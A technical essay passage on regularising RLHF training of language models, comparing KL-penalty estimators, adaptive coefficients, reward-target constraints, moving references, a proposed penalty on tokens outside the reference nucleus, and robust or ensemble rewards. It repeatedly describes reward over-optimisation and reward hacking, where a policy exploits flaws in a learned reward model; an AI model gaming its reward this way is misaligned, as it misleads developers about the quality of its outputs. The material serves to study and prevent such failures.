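Training follows the gradient of the penalty, which can be inaccurate even when the estimate of the penalty is accurate. An implementation can add the penalty to the reward, where the optimiser treats it as a plain number, like a reward model's score, or to the loss, which the software differentiates directly. GRPO, a widely used successor to PPO, made it popular to put the penalty in the loss.

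A change in the policy's parameters alters the KL divergence in two ways: it changes the log-ratio of each token, and it changes which tokens the policy writes. Differentiating an estimate on tokens already drawn captures only the change in the log-ratios. For K1 this part averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

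With K1 in the loss, the penalty doesn't restrain the policy at any value of β, and a larger coefficient only adds more noise to the updates. K2 gives a biased estimate of the divergence but has the correct gradient for a single choice. K3 in the loss does restrain the policy, but Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that its gradient is that of the divergence in the opposite order, of reference from policy. They consider this an accident because the restraint comes entirely from the term added to reduce noise, and doubling that term would double the restraint while leaving the estimate correct on average.

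The opposite order leads to a different optimal policy,

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{rev}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\nu - r(y)}$$

where the constant ν makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the two equally likely responses, one of them overrated by 2 points, the odds at β = 0.1 are now 40 to 1 instead of 490 million to 1. That looks like an improvement. But the overrated response that starts a million times less likely now gets half of the probability at β = 1, where the intended penalty would have left it with less than 0.001%. The reversed divergence averages over what the reference writes. It grows when the policy abandons the reference's usual responses and hardly reacts when the policy adds an unusual one. As protection against text that the reward model has never seen, it is a poor substitute.

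Responses of many tokens introduce another error. A token affects the penalty at its own position and also, by steering the text, at every later position. The correct gradient weights the push on each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards:

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{s=t}^{T}\log\rho_s\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

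A loss that sums a separate penalty for each token keeps only the term with s = t. Samuel and colleagues' sum over the vocabulary removes sampling noise at each position, but differentiating it as a loss also omits the later terms. Putting K1 in the reward includes them, because reinforcement learning already credits each token with the rewards that follow it.

Tang and Munos first tested these claims on an artificial problem with 100 possible outputs. Drawing more samples brought the correct gradient estimates closer to the true gradient, while the errors of the incorrect ones levelled off. When they used each method only to reduce the divergence, the divergence grew with K1 in the loss because the policy drifted at random.

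Results with language models depended on how far the model was from the reference. One experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 mathematics prompts. With β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at each KL divergence, probably because forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the models are close. K1 in the loss needed the most divergence to reach a given reward, whatever the coefficient. Another experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them, which was large at the start. K3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster still.

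Shah and colleagues compared K1 and K3 in both placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with four values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator | Placement | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable at some coefficients |
| K3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
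| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward led to higher accuracy than K3 in the loss at β = 0.05. The relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions with the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% with the Llama model. Tang and Munos had found hardly any difference between K3 in the loss and a correct gradient, but their coefficient was fifty times smaller, so either penalty would have mattered less. Both studies used a program to check the answers, so neither measured how a wrong gradient affects over-optimisation of a learned reward model, where the calculation above suggests that it could matter more.

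Tang and Munos name Open Instruct and TRL, two widely used training libraries, among the projects that these errors might affect. A reader can therefore learn little from a published β without knowing which KL estimator was used and where the penalty was applied.

### Steering β towards a KL target

Developers can also let a program set the coefficient. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the tenth lecture of his course, notes that the idea is older than RLHF: the PPO paper of 2017 included a variant that doubled or halved its penalty coefficient to keep a KL divergence near a target. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a gentler controller in 2019, in the first paper that applied RLHF to language models. They chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β after each update:

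$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \min\!\big(0.2,\ \max(-0.2,\ D_t/D^{*} - 1)\big)$$

Here D_t is the measured divergence and D\* is the target. β rises when the policy has drifted too far from the reference and falls when it is too close. Clipping e_t at ±0.2 limits each update to a 2% change, so β takes 35 updates to double and about 117 to grow tenfold.

The controller sets β automatically, so β no longer has to be tuned to the scale of the reward. If the reward model's scores are ten times as large, β becomes ten times as large too. The controller adds three settings of its own, which are a target in nats, a gain (the 0.1 in the formula) and a clipping range. The gain and the range probably need little tuning, but the target needs a careful choice. The controller doesn't show where the gold reward peaks, and a target that suits short answers is tight for long ones.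 In Gao and colleagues' experiments the coefficient affected only where training settled, so setting a KL target amounts to choosing a stopping point. Lambert gives a more modest advantage, which is that runs with different random seeds end at the same divergence and can therefore be compared.

The controller also works only if the gradient of the KL penalty restrains the policy. With K1 in the loss it doesn't, so the controller would respond to drift by raising β, which would only add noise. According to Lambert, developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty. TRL has removed its version of the controller.

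### Stopping at a reward target

Moskovitz and colleagues set the target in units of reward. They call the proxy reward at which true quality peaks the proxy point, θ, and train the policy to reach θ while staying as close as possible to the reference. Dai and colleagues call this method Constrained PPO. For one reward model with average score r̄, the training objective is

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + m\,(\bar r - \theta)$$

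Training also adjusts the multiplier m, which rises while the average score is below θ and falls once it is above. One version keeps m from falling below zero, while another lets it become negative, so that the policy loses reward for overshooting θ.

Dividing the objective by a positive m gives r̄ − D_KL/m plus a constant, which is the usual penalised objective with β = 1/m. With a single reward model, the method therefore selects from the same family of optimal policies as an ordinary KL penalty and differs only in how it chooses one, replacing β with θ. With several reward models, it also removes the weights for combining them. This is a larger gain, because each reward model can stop being informative at a different score, so no single stopping time suits them all.

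Finding the threshold θ requires the gold reward. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 on two automatic scores, one for overlap with a reference reply and one for matching its intent, and used an average of other text metrics as the gold reward. They first ran PPO on each score separately, without a KL penalty, and recorded the score at which the gold reward peaked. Because the two scores are correlated, the best pair of thresholds differed from these separate peaks, so they fitted a surface to the results of many runs and took its maximum. Another version of the method uses less compute by searching for the thresholds within a single run, but it still evaluates the gold reward repeatedly. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that a developer able to run those evaluations could also use them to decide when to stop training.

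A value of θ measured in runs without a penalty may also be too low for runs with one. Gao and colleagues found that penalised runs had higher proxy rewards at the same KL divergence but no higher gold rewards. If that holds generally, a penalised run reaches θ at a smaller divergence than an unpenalised one and stops before gold reward peaks. The constraint also applies to the average reward, which can equal θ even when the reward model badly overrates some responses, if the rest score low. When Dai and colleagues adapted the method as a baseline for a single learned reward model, they too located θ with unpenalised runs and a gold model.

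### Moving the reference

The remaining remedy keeps a constraint but updates its target as the policy changes. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, the policy writes a response, and a prompt instructs the frozen reference model to correct any mistakes in it and copy everything else. Training then pushes the policy towards the corrected version, with weight η. If the reference model changes nothing, the policy is in effect trained on its own response, and the constraint is close to zero. A filter discards any correction that does not score higher than the original.

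In the paper's training curves, both divergence and reward levelled off early under a fixed KL penalty. Training without a constraint collapsed, while the refiner run kept gaining reward as it moved away from the reference. On four programming benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 25.2% before training, 29.3% after training with DAPO, an established method, and 33.0% with the refiner added. Adding the refiner made training take 48% longer. The setting favoured the refiner somewhat, because the experimenters had raised the learning rate until PPO with a default KL penalty began to collapse, then tuned the penalty to restore stability.

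The refiner removes β but adds η, as well as a refiner prompt and a filter. When η was too large, the reward rose quickly at first, but responses became less varied and the final reward was limited. The filter is the greater concern when the reward model is learned. If the policy has found a response that the reward model overrates, a correction will often score lower and the filter will discard it, which removes the constraint where the policy most needs one. This matters less for programs scored by tests. The paper's dialogue curves show the reward model's own score, so they can't rule out over-optimisation. The refiner can also miss obvious errors. In one example, it repeated the policy's unlikely claim that a honey mushroom had been found in space debris, an answer the paper counts as accurate.

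A simpler approach copies the policy into the reference from time to time. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, which train on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. They either replaced the reference with the policy every τ steps or blended a fraction α of the policy's parameters into it at every step. At equal KL divergence from the original model, their versions scored higher than the fixed-reference versions on measures such as coherence and helpfulness.

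DPO with a moving reference model still requires β and adds a second setting, either τ or α, to which the results are sensitive. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summarisation, GPT-4 preferred the moving reference in 47% of comparisons and ordinary DPO in 42% when τ was 512. At τ = 64 the figures were 30% and 60%, and at α = 0.8 they were 19% and 75%.

The formula for the optimal policy suggests why updating the reference frequently is risky, at least for reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model. Training to the optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). If the result becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so N rounds produce the same policy as one round with the original reference and a coefficient of β/N. Ten rounds at β = 1 turn the odds of 7 to 1 for a response overrated by 2 points into 490 million to 1, even though no single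 round used a weak penalty.

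## The case for penalising tokens outside the reference nucleus

The proposal to penalise only tokens outside the reference nucleus comes from offline reinforcement learning, where researchers faced a similar problem years earlier, mostly with simulated robots.

### Support matching in offline reinforcement learning

An offline learner learns from a fixed record of another policy's actions and cannot try new ones. It fits a Q-function, which estimates the total reward that will follow an action, and then prefers actions with high estimates. The estimates are reasonable for actions in the record but are guesses for other actions, and maximisation selects the guesses that are too high. Because the learner never carries out these actions during training, the errors are not corrected.

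In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), Kumar, Fu and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on recordings of an expert controlling a simulated running robot. The Q-function predicted enormous rewards, but the policy earned negative ones, and more recordings did not help. Recordings of random actions caused much less trouble because they cover every kind of action.

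One remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour distribution μ, which produced the data. Kumar and colleagues objected that this is stricter than necessary. If μ is nearly uniform, a policy close to it acts almost at random, even when the data are good enough to learn a much better one. To avoid bad estimates, the policy only has to stay away from actions that are rare in the data. They therefore proposed permitting any action whose probability under μ exceeds a threshold ε, and letting the policy divide its probability freely among the permitted actions.

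Their analysis shows what the threshold trades off. For a set Π of permitted policies, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta \;+\; \frac{\alpha(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now, and δ̄ is the Q-function's average fitting error under the permitted policies that make that error largest. C(Π) measures how far permitted policies can lead away from the situations in the data, and α(Π) measures what the learner loses if the best policy is not permitted. Lowering ε permits more policies, which increases C and reduces α.

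Kumar and colleagues did not know μ, so BEAR, the first implementation, approximated the theory by comparing a few sampled actions from each policy using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With so few samples, MMD roughly measures whether two distributions cover the same actions. On data from a mediocre policy, this worked better than a KL constraint, even a hand-tuned one. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) classed BEAR as one distance penalty among several. *BRAC+* (2021) found that KL divergence generally did better than MMD across six tasks. On two of them, where the data mixed different kinds of behaviour, MMD gave low penalties to actions outside the data, and the policy never beat plain imitation. The disagreement between these results is mostly about MMD, which is a loose substitute for a support constraint.

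*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) estimated μ with a neural network and penalised each action by −λ log μ. Its method, SPOT, scored a total of 773 on nine locomotion tasks, against 699 for the best competitor. But the penalty also applies inside the support, where it is larger for an action with a probability of 0.1 than for one with a probability of 0.6.

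A flat penalty removes that remaining pressure. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed penalty λ to any action outside the support and none to actions inside it. The paper illustrates the difference with a small grid on which an agent must follow a zigzag path. The data came from a policy that made the right move less and less often as it neared the goal. A policy trained with a KL penalty copied this decline. SPOT's policy made the right moves until they became rare in the data, then switched to the more common wrong ones.

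On the nine locomotion tasks, the flat penalty scored 818 and beat SPOT on eight. It compared best with other methods on data from mediocre policies. On six maze tasks it scored 374 to SPOT's 360, a difference well within the variation between runs. Some of the gain came from a better estimate of μ, but the flat penalty still beat SPOT's penalty when both used the same estimate.

Gao, Guo and colleagues also varied λ and the boundary on one dataset. A small λ failed to constrain the policy, but once λ was large, its exact value hardly mattered. A moderate boundary worked best. With a less accurate estimate of μ, the flat penalty did poorly in many environments, because a small error near the boundary switches the whole penalty on or off.

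That weakness should be smaller in language models, because the reference model gives an exact probability for every token. Other parts of the offline argument transfer less well. A Q-function learns partly from its own estimates, so errors spread from later steps to earlier ones, and much of Kumar and colleagues' theory concerns limiting this spread. A reward model stays fixed and scores a finished response, so it doesn't spread errors this way. Only the simpler point that maximisation finds overestimates outside the training data still applies.

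Offline methods also use the estimator's training data to set the boundary, as Dai and colleagues do for reward models. The nucleus rule uses the reference policy in place of that data.

### Choosing the boundary

Any boundary on a softmax reference needs a probability cut-off, and the total probability of the tokens below it can be large. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the usual vocabulary size as 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. If 50,000 tokens each have a probability of one in a million, their total probability is 5%.

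The table compares three cut-offs at two invented positions in a text. At the first, the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.91, another 0.08, and 10,000 others one in a million each. At the second, any of 1,000 names would fit, and each has a probability of 0.001.

| Cut-off | Confident position | Open position |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k with k = 50 | Keeps both likely tokens and 48 implausible ones | Keeps 50 names |
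| Top-p with p = 0.9 | Keeps only the first token | Keeps 900 names |
| Threshold of 0.0001 | Keeps the two likely tokens | Keeps all 1,000 names |

Top-k allows too many tokens at the first position and too few at the second. Top-p adapts the number of tokens it keeps, but it excludes a token with an 8% chance because another token already covers 90%. Qian, Xu and Dupenloup note in their Stanford student project, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, that top-p can discard a token with a probability of up to 1 − p this way.

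An absolute threshold is closest to the definition in offline reinforcement learning, but the same number has to suit every position. With a threshold of 0.002, none of the names would qualify. Qian and colleagues also describe a rule that lowers the threshold where the distribution is spread out. It sets the threshold to the smaller of ε and a multiple of exp(−h), where h is the entropy. At the open position exp(−h) is 0.001, so with a multiple of 0.3 the threshold is at most 0.0003 and every name qualifies.

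The choice affects which improvements the policy can learn. In the previous section's comparison, the reference wrote a better style of answer 1% of the time and an overrated response about one time in a million. If a single token decides each choice, a threshold of 0.0001 allows the better style and excludes the overrated response. A nucleus at p = 0.9 excludes both, because the usual style has a probability of 99% and fills the nucleus by itself. p would have to exceed 0.99 to include the better style. A value of p that works well for generating text may therefore be too low for training, where the constraint has to allow good answers that the reference rarely writes.

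### Building the penalty

In each round of training, the policy first writes a complete response. A single pass of the frozen reference over that text then produces a next-token distribution for every position, given the prompt and the tokens that the policy wrote up to that point. The KL penalty already requires this pass. At each position t the program finds the reference nucleus N_t and subtracts c points of reward if the sampled token lies outside it:

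$$r_t = -c\,\mathbb{1}[\,y_t \notin N_t\,] \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. To check the condition, the program adds up the probabilities of all tokens that the reference ranks above the sampled one. If the sum is at least p, the sampled token is outside the nucleus.

Over a whole response, the policy receives a total of r(x, y) − c·n, where n is the number of tokens outside their nuclei. One such token increases this total only if it raises the score r by more than c. If all scores lie within a range of R points, any c above R ensures that every response without outside tokens receives a higher total than any response with one. Learned reward models have no such fixed range, so in practice c has to exceed the largest overestimate that an outside token can produce, which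 nobody knows in advance.

The expected charge at a position is c times the total probability that the policy gives to tokens outside the nucleus. A second version could penalise this total directly, which is less noisy. If the policy puts 5% of its probability outside the nucleus, the sampled charge is c one time in 20 and zero otherwise, while the direct charge is always 0.05c.

The sampled penalty belongs in the reward, and the total belongs in the loss. The sampled penalty does nothing in the loss because it is always 0 or 1, and the derivative of a constant is zero. If the total is added to the reward instead, it has no effect on the position where it arises, because it is the same whichever token the policy draws there. It can then only discourage earlier tokens that lead to positions where the total is high. If the total is used only in the loss, it acts on the current position but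 omits that effect on earlier tokens. The sampled penalty in the reward affects both the current token and earlier ones, which is the main argument for it despite the noise.

Hard masking is stricter. It sets the probability of every outside token to zero, rescales the rest and samples from them, so there is no c to choose. But the reference has to run alongside the policy during generation instead of once afterwards. Training with the mask also never directly teaches the policy to avoid outside tokens, so it may produce them once the mask is removed. Developers would have to deploy both models or accept that risk. Wu and colleagues drew a similar distinction among offline methods. Those that built the constraint into the policy needed extra networks to choose actions, and the slowest took more than twice as long to run as SPOT, which applies its penalty only during training.

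NLPO, the method that Qian and colleagues set out to improve, already masks tokens outside a top-p nucleus during reinforcement learning of language models. But it takes the nucleus from the model being trained, so the boundary moves as the policy changes.

### An example with five tokens

Suppose a response is a single token chosen from A, B, C, D and E. The reward model scores the first four correctly but gives E a score of 3 when its true value is −1. With p = 0.9, the reference model's nucleus is A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to 0.95.

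| Token | Score | True worth | Reference | KL penalty, β = 0.5 | KL penalty, β = 2 | Nucleus penalty, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 60% | 11% | 55% | 0% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 25% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 12% | 100% |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| E | 3 | −1 | 1% | 76% | 4% | 0% |
| Average score | | | 0.13 | 2.31 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Average true worth | | | 0.09 | −0.72 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

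The last three columns show the optimal policy under each rule. At β = 0.5, E's three-point lead over A multiplies its odds relative to A by about 400, and a token that the reference almost never produced gets most of the probability. Raising β to 2 holds E to 4%, but C, the best token, rises only from 10% to 12%. With these numbers, no value of β gives a better policy than the reference, because the harm from E always outweighs the gain from C.

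Under the nucleus rule, E scores 3 − c and C scores 0.5, so the optimal policy puts all its probability on C once c is above 2.5. This policy is 2.3 nats from the reference. Under a KL constraint of 2.3 nats, the policy with the highest average score would put 64% of its probability on E.

Applying SPOT's kind of penalty to the same tokens shows why flatness matters. If we add λ times each token's log-probability under the reference to its score, E is the best token when λ is below 0.73 and A is the best when λ is higher. C is never the best, because any λ large enough to rule out E also penalises C, relative to A, by more than C's half-point advantage.

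The optimal policy under a flat penalty can also change abruptly as c changes. At c = 2.4, E is worth 0.6, slightly more than C, so the optimal policy always produces E. A KL penalty that is somewhat too weak at least leaves some probability on other tokens.

The comparison also depends on where the reward model goes wrong. Suppose now that it correctly scores E at −1 but overrates C, scoring it 0.5 when its true worth is −1. The nucleus rule still puts all the probability on C, so the average true worth is −1. The KL penalty gives C 21% at β = 0.5 and 12% at β = 2, for averages of −0.15 and −0.07, compared with −0.06 for the reference. A KL penalty limits how far the score of any token can move the policy, while the nucleus rule doesn't limit the effect of errors on tokens inside the nucleus.

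A token's being inside the nucleus is weak evidence that the reward model scores it accurately. As Aboulalaâ puts it, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct", and the reward model's training data may not cover even a typical token well. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) seems better in this respect because it derives its constraint from a compressed representation inside the reward model, which it also uses to detect outlying responses. What counts as unusual then depends on the reward model and not on the reference. Any token-level boundary can also miss a response that is very unlikely as a whole, since each of its tokens may still be likely.

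### Collapse inside the nucleus

The policy in the example always answers C. This is the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. The nucleus rule doesn't prevent it, because the rule only limits which tokens are permitted, and the policy can still put all its probability on one of them. The rule can provide only the first of the two benefits that *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* attributes to the KL penalty, which are keeping responses plausible under the reference and avoiding this kind of collapse.

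The two penalties can be combined, with the nucleus penalty suppressing implausible tokens and a small KL penalty preserving some variety. With c = 3 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy in the original example gives C 86%, B 11%, A 3% and E less than 0.1%. The average true worth is 0.45, a little below the result with the nucleus penalty alone. With only the KL penalty at β = 0.1, E would get practically all the probability. The combination requires choosing β again, but the choice matters less because the nucleus penalty already limits errors outside the nucleus. The combination helps much less against an error inside the nucleus, since C still gets 86% if it is the overrated token.

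The training objective could also include an entropy bonus restricted to the nucleus. Çağatan and Akgün's runs with an entropy bonus often failed, but those runs did not restrict the policy to text that was plausible under a reference model, so they do not show whether the bonus would work within the nucleus.

### Setting p and c

Like β, the penalty c is in points of reward, so doubling the reward model's scores means doubling c. But c is easier to choose in one respect, because the optimal policy under the nucleus rule is the same for every sufficiently large c, whereas too large a β keeps the policy from learning anything. The offline experiments are consistent with this, since a large λ worked about as well as a larger one. Choosing p is harder, because too low a value excludes good answers that the reference rarely gives, and too high a value allows tokens that the reward model may misjudge.

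A very large c causes trouble at the start of training, when the policy is identical to the reference. In the example, the reference leaves the nucleus 5% of the time. If that rate held at every position, a 200-token response would contain ten outside tokens on average, and only about one response in 28,000 would contain none. With c = 3, the average penalty is 30 points, with a standard deviation of about 9 points between responses if the positions are independent. Differences in score might be only a point or two, so training would at first mostly teach the policy to stop drawing tokens from the tail of its distribution. It could also teach the policy to write shorter responses, because a 20-token response incurs an average penalty of only 3 points.

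This drawback may be temporary. Once the policy has learned to avoid the tail, it behaves like the reference with nucleus sampling, which many developers would use anyway, and the reward can then guide further changes. Developers could also start with a small c and raise it, or fine-tune the policy on nucleus samples first.

Another option is to penalise only the amount by which the policy's total outside probability exceeds the reference's. This removes the initial penalty, but it lets the policy put all the permitted outside probability on one token. In the example, the optimal policy would give C 95% and E 5%, five times E's probability under the reference. This does little harm on average in a one-token response, but in a long response, allowing 5% at every position would give the policy many chances to insert an overrated token.

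No published experiment appears to have tested the soft penalty on a language model by applying a fixed penalty to tokens outside a frozen reference's nucleus. The nearest direct evidence comes from simulated robots, whose policies choose movements rather than words. Related methods for language models mask tokens or use a different boundary, so they do not show how the soft penalty would behave. The soft penalty's absence from practice is weak evidence against it. Lambert observes that many regularisers other than the usual KL penalty appear in the literature and are gone by the next model in the same line of research, often because they stabilised a set-up that developers could later simplify.

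The synthetic set-up of Gao, Schulman and Hilton would suit a first test. Researchers could train two groups of policies against the same proxy reward model, one with several values of p and c and the other with several values of β, and compare the highest gold reward that each group reaches. They would also need to measure how varied the responses are, since a policy that had collapsed onto one good answer per prompt could still get the highest gold reward.

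## The case for training without a reference constraint

A KL penalty and a nucleus penalty both restrict the policy and leave the reward unchanged. In the five-token example, either one can make the overrated token E less likely, but the reward model still scores it at 3 when its true worth is −1. Some researchers conclude that developers should improve the reward and drop the constraint. They can also point out that many models trained on problems with checkable answers had no KL penalty.

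### Allowing for errors in the scores

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue for changing the reward. They imagine an adversary who can change the scores of the possible responses to a prompt by δ points in total. A policy's regret is the highest score after the change minus the policy's average score after the change. Their method, DRRO, looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

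The adversary does the most damage by adding all δ points to a single response. If that is response i, which the policy gives with probability π_i, the regret is

$$r_i + \delta\,(1-\pi_i) - \sum_j \pi_j r_j$$

The regret is large when a high-scoring response is rare under the policy, so the policy limits regret by giving some probability to every response that might turn out to be the best.

Suppose two responses score 1 and 0, and δ is 2. DRRO gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%, which minimises the worst-case regret. The regret is 0.75 whichever response's score the adversary raises. The older method of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) maximises the worst-case score. It would give each response 50%, because the adversary would otherwise take the 2 points from the likelier one. DRO therefore ignores the first response's higher score, while DRRO still favours that response.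 Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that DRRO's policy is at least as good as DRO's if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, even when its scores are inaccurate.

That condition fails when an overrated response ranks first, as E does in the five-token example. DRRO gives E 94% of the probability at δ = 5 and 31% at δ = 20. Larger values of δ move the policy towards equal probabilities, so E never falls below 20%. A KL penalty with β = 2 held E to 4%, because the reference rarely produced it. DRRO's formula contains no reference probabilities, so it gives fluent text no advantage over gibberish, like an entropy bonus. In practice, training starts from an ordinary language model, which limits this problem. The algorithm draws 16 responses to each prompt, adds a bonus to those that score highly relative to their current probability, and makes a standard GRPO update.

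To test the method, the researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on prompts from a public set of conversations. The proxy reward model had 184 million parameters and agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of response pairs. The table shows each method's highest gain in gold reward over the initial policy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Highest gold reward |
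|---|---|
| DRRO, bonus shared among responses, δ rising during training | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| DRRO, bonus to one response per prompt | 1.17 |
| Five reward models, average minus variance | 1.00 |
| Dai and colleagues' support constraint | 0.96 |
| Five reward models, average | 0.94 |
| DRO | 0.79 |

The KL coefficient was zero in every run, so the experiment does not compare DRRO with the KL penalty it is meant to improve on. Wang, Liu and Blanchet also searched 20 combinations of settings for the winning version and used the gold model to tune the method. Some of DRRO's lead over GRPO may come from that tuning.

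The winning version also keeps the reference model. It raises δ in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the reference, on the basis of an inequality that holds for every positive λ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

Here h is the size of the reward model's error on a response. The last term depends only on the reference, so the bound on the average error loosens as the policy drifts. DRRO therefore drops the penalty but keeps its underlying assumption that scores become less reliable as KL divergence grows.

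A comparison of three proxies more directly supports improving the reward. When the proxy agreed with the gold model on only 73.6% of pairs, over-optimisation was severe and the methods' results differed widely. When it agreed on 95.2%, the methods ended with similar results. However, the best proxy and the gold model were built on the same DeBERTa architecture, so they may share errors that human judges would notice.

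### Combining several reward models

A more familiar fix is an ensemble, in which developers train several reward models and combine their scores, often subtracting a penalty where their scores differ. If four of five models score a response at 2 and the fifth scores it at −3, the average is 1 and the variance is 4. Subtracting the variance as the penalty gives −3, so training discourages the response even though four of the models scored it positively.

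If all five models score the response at 2, the variance is zero and the score stays at 2, even if that score is wrong. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can easily share an error, such as a preference for length. Eisenstein and co-authors reported in 2024 that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward.

In the experiment above, both ensembles did worse than PPO and GRPO with a single proxy. This is weak evidence against ensembles, because their five members were small models that learned only from the experiment's own comparisons. The single proxy was larger and had already been trained as a reward model. An ensemble of five models of that quality might have done better, but scoring would have taken about five times as much compute.

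### Recipes with no KL penalty

When a program rather than a reward model checks the answers, a correct answer is correct even if the reference model was unlikely to write it, so distance from the reference is no longer a sign that the reward is wrong. DAPO removes the KL term from GRPO for long chains of reasoning, arguing that a large divergence need not be suppressed if it improves the reasoning.

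The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), on the large language model of that name, gives a shorter reason: "to accelerate RL improvement". The reasoning stage of the model's training mixed mathematics, science, programming and problems that require tools, with a reward of 0 or 1 for each response. Some of those rewards came from judge models, so the recipe extends a little beyond answers that a program can check. Lambert adds that the developer Moonshot AI used neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy in its recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.

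In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. According to Lambert, one of the paper's authors, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits the penalty (β = 0). This recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%. Accuracy on competition mathematics, which was not in the training data, rose from 72.2% to 93.3% with the same tools. At least for this model, training without a penalty did not reduce skills outside the training tasks.

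Reinforcement learning may also limit drift without a penalty, since the policy learns only from responses it already produces. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues and cited by Lambert, found that among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach one with a low KL divergence from the original model. It also found that this divergence explained 96% of the variance in how much a model forgot. But this tendency doesn't prevent over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues observed mostly in runs without a KL penalty.

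### Limits that returned with tool use

When a model uses tools, a single task can take dozens of turns, and a different kind of drift becomes a problem. Developers generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and small numerical differences between the programs give the same token different probabilities. Asynchronous training adds to the mismatch. According to Lambert, training in the terminal experiments was stable below five turns and became increasingly unstable beyond ten.

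The usual remedy is to ignore tokens to which the training program and the generating program assign very different probabilities. *GLM-5* divides the training program's probability for a token by the generating program's and discards the token if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. A token with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.04, for example, has a ratio of 2.5 and so doesn't affect the update. Ivison and colleagues apply a similar rule based on the difference between the probabilities. Their runs still often collapsed after 300 steps, until the team computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, drew more responses per prompt and made the simulated computers more reliable.

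These rules serve the same purpose as PPO's step-size limit and don't test whether a high-scoring response deserves its score. So none of these recipes restores the KL penalty for tool use. They are only a few prominent examples, though, and open-instruct, the code that Ivison and colleagues extended, still includes a KL penalty.

A pull towards earlier models does return in the last stage of *GLM-5*. Training on one objective after another had eroded earlier skills, so the developers used checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers. For each token that the policy writes, the training signal is

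$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is the token-level KL penalty with a teacher in place of the reference model and no other reward. The developers removed the penalty while the model learned new skills, then used nearly the same term to recover old ones.

### Losing alternative solutions

A model's accuracy on a single attempt can rise while its answers become less varied. Researchers call the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts pass@k. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem in a test, and its attempts are independent. Its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@8 is about 98%. If training makes it solve 60% of the problems every time and the rest never, its pass@1 rises to 60%, but its pass@8 falls to 60%.

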